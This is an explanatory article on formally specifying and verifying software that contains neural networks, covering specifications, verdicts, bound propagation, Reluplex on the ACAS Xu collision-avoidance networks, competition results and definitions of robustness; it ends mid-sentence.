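# Formal specification and verification of software with AI components

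## What a formal method is asked and what it answers

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a computer system should do and establishing whether it does so. They developed around hardware and conventional software. In a review for *Communications of the ACM*, Wing (2021) counts among their early successes checking the protocols that keep processor caches consistent and detecting bugs in device drivers, and names Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the firms that now use them. Much software today, however, contains *learned components*, which no programmer wrote line by line. The obstacle detector in a self-driving car, for example, is usually a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour engineers fitted to a large collection of examples.

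Using a formal method involves the same four things with or without a learned component: a precise statement of what is desired (the *property*), the thing to be checked (the *entity*), everything assumed in the check (the *basis*) and the answer (the *verdict*).

### A sorting routine and an empty list

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates all four with a program that sorts a list of numbers. The program is the entity, and the required property is that its output be in increasing order: if the output is y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, then y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ … ≤ yₙ. A given program either has this property or doesn't, though other properties, such as an error rate, hold to a measurable degree. A *specification* is the set of all the properties that an entity must have, written in a language with an exact meaning. So far this one contains only the ordering property. A *verifier* is a tool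 that searches for a proof of the property or for a case that breaks it. Here it returns yes, meaning that the output is in order for every possible input.

A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list also gets a yes from the verifier, because an empty list contains no pair of items in the wrong order. The verdict is correct, since the specification does not require the output to keep the items of the input.

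The fix is to add a second property, that the output must be a rearrangement of the input, with every value occurring as often in one as in the other. If the two lists only had to contain the same values, a program could turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2 and still pass. The second property relates the output to the input, whereas the ordering property concerned only the output. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, gives the general form as ∀x, y. P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y). This means that for every input x and output y, if the *precondition* P is true of x, then the *postcondition* Q is true of x and y together. Even sorting needs a precondition on a real computer, because standard floating-point arithmetic includes a special value, "not a number", that is neither smaller nor larger than anything else. No list of two or more items that contains it can count as ordered.

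The basis includes the precondition and many conditions that programmers rarely write down, such as that the compiler translates the program faithfully, that no other program alters the list halfway through, and that the memory keeps what it stores. Research papers call parts of this the environment, the assumptions or the data specification, and "basis" covers all of them. An entity *conforms* to the specification if it has the specified properties whenever the basis holds.

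### Yes, no and unknown

A verdict of no normally comes with a *counterexample*, an input or a whole run of the system that the basis allows and that violates the property. For example, a routine that walks along the list once, swapping any neighbours in the wrong order, returns 2, 1, 3 when given 3, 2, 1. Anyone can confirm this counterexample by running the program. A yes is harder to confirm from outside, so some tools also return a proof or certificate (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*).

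Definitions of a verifier often include only these two verdicts. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), for example, a verifier is a tool that returns either true, or false with a counterexample. In practice, a tool may also run out of time or memory, or use approximations too coarse to decide. The verdict is then unknown, which reflects the limits of the tool and is not evidence for or against the entity. This happens with neural networks because verifying them is hard. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), exact decision procedures for the most popular kinds of network and property face an NP-complete problem, for which no known method is fast in the worst case, and networks of more than a few million neurons remain a challenge. Practical tools have nevertheless improved quickly, according to *Do Feature Interactions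 Break Explainability?* (2026).

### The question in symbols

The shortest notation is M ⊨ P, which reads "M satisfies P". M is the program itself or an abstract model of it, and P is the property. In one of Wing's examples, M is a program whose parts run at the same time and use locks to avoid interfering with each other, and P is freedom from deadlock, where the parts wait for one another forever.

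M ⊨ P does not show what the claim assumes about M's environment, so for a system that reacts to its surroundings, researchers often write E, M ⊨ P, read as "given the environment E, M satisfies P". If M is a device driver, E might be a model of the operating system around it. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses a similar form, S ∥ E ⊨ Φ, or "the system S composed with the environment E satisfies the property Φ". Composition means that the two run together, each taking the other's output as input. For example, a braking controller sends a command to a model of the car and the road, and the model returns the next sensor reading. The property has to hold on every possible joint run.

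For a model produced by machine learning, Wing (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, proposes D, M ⊨ P: "given the assumptions D about the data, M satisfies P". D covers both the data engineers used to train and test the model and the data it will receive later. A sorting routine should work on every list, but an obstacle detector doesn't have to work on every possible grid of pixels, since nearly all of them look like static. Somebody therefore has to describe the inputs that count, for instance as a probability distribution, and that description is hard to write and hard to check. For conventional programs, the symbol ⊨ stands for ordinary logic and the tools built on it. Wing suggests that for learned models it may instead stand for probabilistic logics or for interval analysis, which calculates with ranges of numbers.

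E and D still omit some of the assumptions behind a proof. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* shows what a full list looks like. seL4 is an operating-system kernel (the core program, which shares out the machine among all the others) with machine-checked proofs. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of hand-written ARM assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code work correctly, that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, and that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. They also assume that the axioms of the logic are consistent and that the proof checker has checked this particular proof correctly.

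### Matching a design, and running tests

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved the central theorem about seL4, that the kernel's code always follows an abstract specification of the kernel. This is a different kind of theorem from "the output is in order". Specialists call the relation *refinement*, meaning that the specification allows everything the code can do. For example, a specification for sorting personnel records might require only that surnames be in alphabetical order, so two people called Smith could appear in either order. A routine that sorts by surname and always puts the younger Smith first refines that specification.

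Refinement lets engineers prove properties of a small design and apply them to a large program, since whatever is true of every run of the design is true of every run of the code. Secrecy properties need extra care because they compare one run with another. Refinement also requires a written design, and a program that exactly matches an insecure design is still insecure. The seL4 project therefore has separate proofs that its specification prevents an application from changing or reading data without authorisation.

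Both kinds of proof cover every input that the basis allows, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody ran. There are 2³²⁰ lists of ten 32-bit integers, about 2 × 10⁹⁶, so testing them all is impossible. This is why the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that tests can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra knew of exceptions. A function of a single byte has only 256 possible inputs, and running all of them amounts to a proof.

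In more than 15 years, the developers of the seL4 kernel have found no functional-correctness defect in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. In the same period they did find small defects in the basis of the proof, in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compiler. The project still runs hundreds of tests for each change to the code, including tests of the specification, which confirm that the kernel's interface is what the developers intended. Donald Knuth had a similar worry in 1977, when he warned readers about a piece of code, saying he had "only proved it correct, not tried it" (quoted in teaching slides on testing, University of Washington, 2014).

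### Always and eventually

A braking system, unlike a sorting routine, keeps running for as long as the car does, and its properties concern the order of events. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for stating such properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic*, the most widely used version in computer science is linear time temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977. It treats time as a sequence of separate instants. G p, "always p", means that p is true now and at every later instant. F p, "eventually p", means that p is true now or at some later instant. For example, G ¬(green₁ ∧ green₂), where ¬ is "not" and ∧ is "and", means that traffic lights never show green in both directions. G(sent → F delivered) means that every message sent will at some point arrive.

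The traffic-light formula is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. The message formula is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. A finite recording that ends with two green lights refutes the traffic-light formula, but no finite recording can refute the message formula, because the message might still arrive later. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so engineers who need the brakes on within half a second use related logics that can measure time. Sorting involves both kinds of property, because a program that runs forever never returns a wrong list, and only the liveness property "it eventually stops" rules it out.

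Seshia and colleagues write the main requirement for an emergency braking system as G[AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ]. This means that whenever the autonomous vehicle is moving, its distance from any object in the environment is greater than Δ. A car that never moves satisfies this formula. As with the empty list, the remedy is to add another property, for example that the car eventually arrives.

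### What a neural network is

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes several weighted sums of them and applies a simple function to each sum. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) writes each sum as zᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ, where the aᵢⱼ are the weights and bᵢ is a constant called the bias. A common choice for the function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

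Bollig presents two tiny networks that are wired identically, with two inputs, three intermediate values and one output. In the first, the intermediate values are ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), and the output is the first plus the second minus the third. The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first term adds x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger and zero otherwise, so a reader can see that the network computes the larger of its two inputs. The second network has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, and Bollig remarks that its function is less clear. It seems to approximate the maximum, giving 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93.

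Suppose the property is that the network's output differs from the larger input by less than 1. If the basis restricts both inputs to the range from 0 to 10, the verdict is yes. The error is piecewise linear, so it is largest at one of a few corner points. Calculated by hand from Bollig's weights, the largest error is about 0.85, for the inputs 10 and 0. If the basis allows the range from −10 to 10, the verdict is no, and the inputs −5 and −3 are a counterexample. All three weighted sums are then negative, so ReLU turns them into zeros and the output is just the final bias of 0.07, although the larger input is −3. Bollig's three sample inputs don't reveal this failure, and a million more tests with positive numbers up to 10 wouldn't either.

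Engineers normally find such weights by *training* the network rather than choosing them directly. They collect examples, each an input xᵢ with the desired output yᵢ, and pick a loss function ℓ that measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. An algorithm then searches for weights w that minimize the average loss over the m examples, (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(w, (xᵢ, yᵢ)), usually with an added penalty on complicated solutions. The examples thus take the place of a written design. Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, treats this as a basic mismatch between machine learning, which specifies with data, and formal methods, which specify with formulas. A finite set of examples does not determine the correct output for any other input. Often nobody could write the missing design. Bollig observes that it is extremely hard to define when a picture shows a dog,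 and that someone who had such a definition would probably not need the network.

A verifier has the network's weights, and a ReLU network is a program made of additions, multiplications and many small if-then-else steps. But the verifier also needs a statement of what the program is meant to do, and that is missing.

### Where networks sit in software

The network's job determines how much of that statement engineers can supply. Seshia and colleagues describe four common arrangements. In *perception*, the network turns sensor data into a description that conventional code acts on. In their emergency braking system, the network finds objects in the camera image, a controller decides whether to brake, the car moves, and the camera takes a new image. The distance formula above gives the whole system a clear requirement, but the network's own task of recognising objects has no formal definition.

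In *end-to-end control*, a network turns sensor data directly into steering and braking commands, as in an experimental self-driving system from Nvidia. The property to be verified concerns the states of the controlled machine, so the verifier needs a model of the machine as well as the network. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists benchmarks and surveys for networks used as controllers separately from those for networks alone.

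Networks also make *stand-alone decisions*, such as whether to approve a loan, where the network is the entire system. Some natural properties here compare one case with another. For example, if two applicants differ only in income, the richer one should not be refused if the poorer one is accepted. The last arrangement is *ordinary computation*, in which a network does a job that conventional programs also do. Seshia and colleagues use the example of sorting. Both properties of the sorting routine, order and preservation of the items, apply unchanged to a neural network that sorts. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) deals with practical cases, such as choosing the picture quality of streamed video and deciding how fast a computer should send data over a busy connection. Older hand-written algorithms exist for these jobs, and their outputs can be used to develop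 a specification.

### Conformance and intent

A verdict of yes means that the entity conforms to its specification, not that the specification is right. Whether it is right depends on the *intent*, which is what the people responsible want from the system before anyone writes it formally. A verifier never receives the intent as an input. The developers of seL4 warn that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Amster and colleagues, who build a tool to detect mismatches between specification and intent, use a benchmark with 182 small programs in the verification language Dafny that pass the verifier even though their formal contracts disagree with the English descriptions beside them.

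In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a simulated smart home they programmed to follow the principle of double effect, an old rule from Catholic theology that, among other things, forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. They assigned a value of −1 to having the lights on, because of the electricity used, and +10 to people's safety. In a simulated fire at night, people needed the lights on to see their way out. Having the lights on was therefore a bad consequence used as the means to a good one, so the house did not evacuate. The system's developers could not agree on a satisfactory repair. A proof that the software followed the principle as formalised would have succeeded. Verification would have exposed the problem only if someone had thought to specify a property such as "if there is a fire, evacuate", which the software would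 have failed to satisfy.

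## How a verifier decides whether a neural network has a property

The following network is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs and one output:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

When x₁ ≥ x₂, the first term equals x₁ − x₂ and the second is zero. Otherwise, the first term is zero and the second equals x₂ − x₁. The output is therefore |x₁ − x₂|, the distance between the inputs. Nobody can work out the function of a large trained network this way, so a verifier needs a procedure that works from the weights alone.

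### Turning the property into a search

The user supplies a precondition and a postcondition. Suppose the precondition is that both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the postcondition is y ≤ 1. The property covers infinitely many inputs, so the verifier negates it and looks for a single input that meets the precondition and breaks the postcondition:

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y > 1

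If a pair of numbers satisfies all of these conditions, it is a counterexample and the verdict is no. If no pair can, the verdict is yes. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) states the general problem in this form, with one condition on the inputs and another that describes the *unsafe* outputs. The tools print "sat", for satisfiable, when a violating input exists and "unsat" when none does, so "unsat" means the network has the property.

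### Bounding the output

A verifier can show that no violating input exists by calculating a range that the output can never leave. *Bound propagation* does this layer by layer. Its simplest form, interval arithmetic, gives every number in the network a lower and an upper limit. If x₁ and x₂ are between 0 and 1, then x₁ − x₂ is at most 1 − 0 = 1 and at least 0 − 1 = −1, and x₂ − x₁ has the same limits. ReLU turns both ranges into the range from 0 to 1, and adding the two results gives a range from 0 to 2.

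This proves that y ≤ 2 but not that y ≤ 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent and so allows both to equal 1 at once, which would require x₁ to be larger and smaller than x₂. The verifier therefore returns "unknown", although the property is true.

A better method keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2, which joins the two ends of its graph. Putting the line in place of each ReLU gives

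y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel and the property is proved. CROWN, a widely used method of this type, draws one line above and one below every ReLU that could be either on or off (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). A refinement called α-CROWN also adjusts the slope of each lower line to get the tightest result.

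The difference between plain interval bounds and CROWN's bounds grows quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split CROWN's work between two graphics processors in a way that required plain intervals for some intermediate layers. Their final bounds matched ordinary CROWN's to within a ten-millionth on a small digit-recognition network labelled 256×2, but differed by more than 700 on a 256×6 network. The looser bounds were still correct, but would rarely be tight enough to prove anything.

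Linear bounds can also be too loose to prove a true property. The postcondition y ≤ x₁ + x₂ holds here because the distance between two non-negative numbers never exceeds their sum. At the input (0, 0), however, the linear bounds allow any output up to 1, although the network's real output is 0. The verifier can't rule out a violation near that corner, so it again returns "unknown".

### Splitting into cases

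The remedy is to consider x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ ≤ x₂ separately. In the first case, x₁ − x₂ is never negative, so the first ReLU passes it on unchanged and the second returns zero. The network reduces to the linear function y = x₁ − x₂. Since x₂ is at least 0, y is at most x₁ + x₂, and since x₁ is also at most 1, y is at most 1. The second case is the same with x₁ and x₂ swapped. Together the cases cover every allowed input, so both properties hold. Even interval arithmetic can now prove y ≤ 1, because in each case one term lies between 0 and 1 and the other is exactly 0.

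A verifier can also split the input region. Cutting the square of allowed inputs into four equal squares and using interval arithmetic on each proves y ≤ 1, though cutting it in half does not. Splitting the input region works well for networks with few inputs. Image classifiers have thousands, so tools for verifying them usually split on the state of a ReLU instead.

*Branch and bound* combines the two ideas. The tool computes bounds, splits any case the bounds don't settle into smaller cases, and repeats this for each of them. The leading tools process thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor.

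### Finding a counterexample

The property y ≤ 0.9 is false. When x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is x₁ − x₂, which is largest at (1, 0). Running the network on that input gives ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1, so the verifier returns (1, 0) as a counterexample.

Many tools look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof, since finding one often takes little computation. Random guessing would work here, because the violating inputs fill two triangles in opposite corners that cover 1% of the square, and a hundred random inputs have about a 63% chance of hitting one. For y ≤ 0.999, the triangles shrink to a millionth of the square and guessing becomes impractical, which happens much sooner in networks with more inputs. Tools therefore follow the slope of the output. Starting from (0.6, 0.5), the output rises as x₁ grows and x₂ shrinks, and a few steps in that direction lead to the counterexample (1, 0). In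 larger networks, this search can stop at an input that satisfies the property even when a counterexample exists elsewhere, so a failed search does not prove that the property holds.

### Soundness, completeness and timeouts

A verifier is *sound* if it never returns yes for a property that fails, and never returns no without a real counterexample. It is *complete* if it always reaches yes or no, given enough time and memory. Interval arithmetic and CROWN are sound but incomplete.

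Splitting on ReLUs makes a method complete. A network has finitely many ReLUs, and once the tool has fixed each of them as on or off, only linear conditions remain, which standard algorithms decide exactly. Splitting the inputs doesn't always make a method complete. In the example, the verifier's upper bound on y stays above zero on every square around (0, 0), however small, while x₁ + x₂ can be zero, so the verifier never decides whether y ≤ x₁ + x₂.

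Time and memory are limited, so even a complete tool sometimes returns "unknown". Standard implementations keep all of a network's weights on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer connecting 4,096 inputs to 262,144 units needs about 4 GB for its weights alone. Spreading the weights over two processors cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the bounds.

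### How hard the problem is

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has a violating input, meaning one that meets a given set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. The difficulty is therefore not specific to case splitting.

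To show this, they translate another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause is true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. A clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

which is 0 if all three parts are 0, and 1 otherwise. A final unit adds up the clauses, and its value equals the number of clauses exactly when all of them are true. Since a network's inputs can also take values such as 0.5, the construction includes extra ReLUs that push another output out of its permitted range unless every input is very close to 0 or 1. A fast method for all ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT fast, and with it every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

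The theorem is about the worst case and does not show that any particular network is hard. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, using gadgets like those above. The organisers knew the right answers in advance, and four tools decided all 100 correctly.

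A second consequence is that a verifier can always justify a no with a short counterexample, but may have no short proof to justify a yes. Unless two classes of problems called NP and coNP are equal, which most specialists doubt, some true properties of networks have only enormous proofs.

### Aircraft collision avoidance and Reluplex

Katz and colleagues tested their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Development had centred on a table listing an advisory for every situation, but the table took up more than 2 GB, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. The prototype replaced it with 45 neural networks that needed less than 3 MB in total. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not show that the networks behaved well in situations between the simulated ones.

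Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second

The outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the *lowest* score. The previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which of the 45 networks the system uses.

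Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. In words, property 3 is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. As a formula, with angles in radians, it is:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 ∧ −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 ∧ ψ ≥ 3.10 ∧ v_own ≥ 980 ∧ v_int ≥ 960
⇒ y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right)

The verifier looks for an input in this region at which y_clear is no larger than any of the other four scores.

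The formula covers much less than the sentence does. At these speeds, the two aircraft would close the distance between them in less than a second. The region is about one forty-millionth, by volume, of the full range of inputs given for property 7. It also covers only one side of a head-on approach. Headings run from −π to π, so an intruder with ψ = −3.13 is also coming almost straight at the aircraft, but property 3 doesn't apply to it. Where property 3 does apply, a network could advise a turn in the wrong direction and still satisfy it.

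Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. Simplex starts with trial values for the variables and repeatedly corrects one that is out of bounds. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and lets their trial values temporarily violate the ReLU rule. It corrects these violations as it goes and splits a ReLU into cases only after correcting it five times. It also tightens the variables' bounds during the search. After it had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined the case for all the others.

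General-purpose tools did far worse than Reluplex on eight simple verification problems about two of the networks. Reluplex solved all eight, in at most 93 seconds each. With four hours per problem, a commercial optimiser solved three, two logic solvers solved two each, and two other logic solvers solved none.

Across the 171 combinations of a network and one of the ten properties, Reluplex proved that the property held in 130, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time on five. It proved property 3 for all 42 networks that Katz and colleagues checked it on, in just under eight hours total. Property 1 limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower, and proving it for 41 networks took about 110 hours.

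Of the refutations, 35 concerned property 2, which says that in the same situation "clear of conflict" never has the *worst* score. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. In those cases the property was wrong, and the networks stayed as they were. The last refutation, of property 8, exposed a real fault. This property requires that, when the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network either repeats it or returns "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input where the network did neither and disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

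### What the tools can decide in 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Every tool receives the same networks and properties, with a time limit for each question, and runs on rented machines of equal cost. A correct yes or no earns 10 points, an answer of "unknown" earns none, and a wrong result loses 150. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools on 25 sets of questions in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, has won every year since 2021.

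The questions still include the ACAS Xu properties, now in 186 combinations with a time limit of 116 seconds each. In 2026 three tools decided all of them, including the five on which Reluplex ran out of time. Part of the improvement comes from the tools' use of graphics processors.

In the main track, α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 yes verdicts and 1,182 no verdicts. It left 208 undecided and gave one wrong result. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (weights and biases) to 138 million. Most questions about image classifiers concerned robustness, roughly that small changes to an image don't change its label, but there were many other kinds, as these examples from Ladner and colleagues show:

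| Network's task | Parameters | Property | Decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft to turn (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Comparisons of scores, such as property 3 | 186 of 186 |
| Classifying sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | One class for a whole box of inputs around a sentence's rewordings | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Database look-ups and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | Limited error; a larger input gives a larger output | 194 of 194 |
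| Setting power output in an electricity grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predictions nearly satisfy the grid's physical limits | 68 of 69 |
| Classifying photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | Same label when between one and all of the pixels change | 18 of 18 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | Same label under small changes to the image | 36 of 45 |
| Classifying small images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label under tiny changes to every pixel | 123 of 200 |

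The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN handled the largest network in the table easily, partly because some of the questions about it let only a few pixels vary. But it could not answer more than a third of the questions about transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. For the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are restricted to 1 and −1, all 36 decisions were counterexamples, so no tool proved any of the properties.

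The 94% is also not the chance of success on a new network. Almost a third of the questions concerned the small sentence classifiers, and without them the share falls to 91%. Many of the rest are deliberately hard, because proposers often remove questions that a basic method can decide. The hardest ordinary questions come from classifiers trained to be robust and easy to verify. With 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions about six such classifiers. The competition used 60 questions about these six, including 36 that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds or had timed out, and the winner decided 38 of the 60.

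An intentionally basic entry called SuperSimple gives some idea of what case splitting contributes. It follows the slope to look for a counterexample, then tries linear bounds, then stops without splitting cases. This settled 46% of the questions. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far short of the winner's 1,182, but proved only 544 properties, compared with the winner's 1,982.

### Wrong answers and proof certificates

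Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one wrong result in the 2026 main track. Agate had 955, mostly because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14 and ACT 10, and three others had one or two each. Vibecheck, which came second overall with 3,108 decisions, had none. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

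These counts are more reliable for no verdicts than for yes verdicts. When a tool returns no, the organisers run the network on its counterexample to check that the property fails. Rounding can make the result unclear in cases very close to the limit, which the 2026 rules treat separately. When a tool returns yes, the organisers have no counterexample to test. Unless they built the question themselves and know the answer, they detect a false yes only if another tool finds a counterexample.

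SobolBox can return yes without proving that the property holds. It samples inputs, improves the most promising ones, and may return yes if the range of outputs it has seen contains no violation. Its developer describes these yes verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". On the worked network, the same approach might find outputs up to 1 and conclude that y ≤ 1, which is true but unproved. SobolBox still received credit for 204 yes verdicts and had only two wrong results. ACT returned yes to all 200 transformer questions, while α,β-CROWN returned yes to 123. ACT's answers may well be right, but the proposers had already removed the questions for which they could find counterexamples, so the set is poorly suited to catching a false yes, as they point out.

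A *proof certificate* is a record of the proof behind a yes answer, detailed enough for a separate program to check without repeating the search. For the property y ≤ 1 of the worked network, a certificate could list the two cases, x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ ≤ x₂, and show how to refute a violation in each. In the first case y equals x₁ − x₂. Multiplying the conditions x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0 each by 1 and adding them gives x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1, which contradicts y > 1. The second case works the same way with the inputs swapped. Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions is contradictory, so every closed case can have such a refutation.

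The checker must confirm that the cases cover all allowed inputs, that each case describes the network correctly, and that the stated sums are correct. This takes far less code than branch and bound on a graphics processor, and people can inspect or formally verify the checker. Anyone who relies on the verdict then has to trust the checker but not the tool that found the proof, whether researchers or an AI wrote that tool.

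Certificates are long because they need a proof for every case that the search closed. Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits to prove property 1 for 41 networks, an average of about 37,000 per network. Katz and colleagues named externally checkable proofs as future work in 2017. Several research groups, including the developers of NeuralSAT, have since published methods for producing them. VNN-COMP does not yet require such proofs, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

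## Properties stated over a component's inputs and outputs

A verifier can only decide a property that somebody has written, and the easiest properties to write for a neural network mention only its inputs and outputs. Seshia and colleagues classify these properties by meaning, such as robustness, monotonicity or fairness, and by how many runs of the network it takes to show a violation. One run can violate a *trace property*, such as a limit on the output, while a *hyperproperty* relates several runs, so showing a violation requires examining at least two together.

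*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a small classifier that shows most of the difficulties. The classifier has one input. Its five training examples are 0, 0.3 and 0.4, labelled 0, and 0.7 and 1, labelled 1. After training, it labels every input from about 0.695 upwards as 1 and everything below as 0, so it classifies all five examples correctly.

### Local robustness

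*Local robustness* means that small changes to one given input x do not change the label:

∀x′. ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ label(x′) = label(x)

The double bars stand for a distance, and ε is the largest distance allowed. Verification research mostly uses the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single number in the input. For a photograph, this lets every pixel become lighter or darker by up to ε, independently of the others.

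With ε = 0.1, the small classifier is robust at 0.4, because every input from 0.3 to 0.5 gets the label 0. It isn't robust at 0.7, because 0.69 gets a different label. The smallest change to 0.7 that alters its label is about 0.005, and some tools look for this number instead of testing a fixed ε.

Since x is fixed, this is the kind of trace property that verifiers handle best. The precondition is a box around x, and the postcondition is that one score stays above all the others. For networks that output a quantity rather than a label, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) defines the property as ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ, where f is the network's function and δ limits the change in output.

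Inputs vary because of problems such as sensor noise and uncleaned data, which *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives as practical reasons for wanting the property. An attacker can also alter them deliberately. Researchers call an altered input that changes the label an *adversarial example*.

Local robustness applies only to inputs near x. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that designers would ideally know whether robustness holds in all the relevant neighbourhoods. Instead, they usually repeat the check around many known examples and report how many pass.

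### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

The obvious way to cover all inputs is to let x vary too. This is *global robustness*:

∀x, x′. ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ label(x′) = label(x)

On an ordinary input space, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, only a classifier that gives every input the same label can satisfy this formula. The line between any two inputs a and b can be divided into n equal steps by points a = p₀, p₁, …, pₙ = b, with n large enough that no step is longer than ε. Global robustness requires p₀ and p₁ to have the same label, then p₁ and p₂, and so on to pₙ, so a and b have the same label.

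In the small classifier, a walk from 0.4 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1 gives the labels 0, 0, 0, 1. The last step, from 0.6 to 0.7, violates the property. With a smaller ε, the walk takes more steps, but one of them still violates the property.

The line doesn't have to be straight, as long as the input space is connected, meaning that it doesn't fall into separate pieces. If some inputs couldn't be reached from a by a chain of steps each no longer than ε, they would all be more than ε away from every input that could be reached, and the space would be in two pieces.

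The proof fails if gaps wider than ε separate the labels. A yes-or-no feature has such a gap because it has no values in between. Realistic photographs of cats and dogs might also form separate groups, but a verifier could use this only if it had a formal description of realistic photographs. Izza and Marques-Silva observe that tools based on automated reasoning instead assume that every input is possible. They conclude that attempts to certify a constant label around every input are "necessarily futile".

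### Allowing for doubt near the boundary

A classifier has to change its label somewhere, but it could be required to show doubt where it does. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, build this into the definition. Most classifiers turn their scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1, using the softmax function e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ). The largest of these numbers is the network's *confidence*. The property now applies only if the confidence at x is above a threshold τ:

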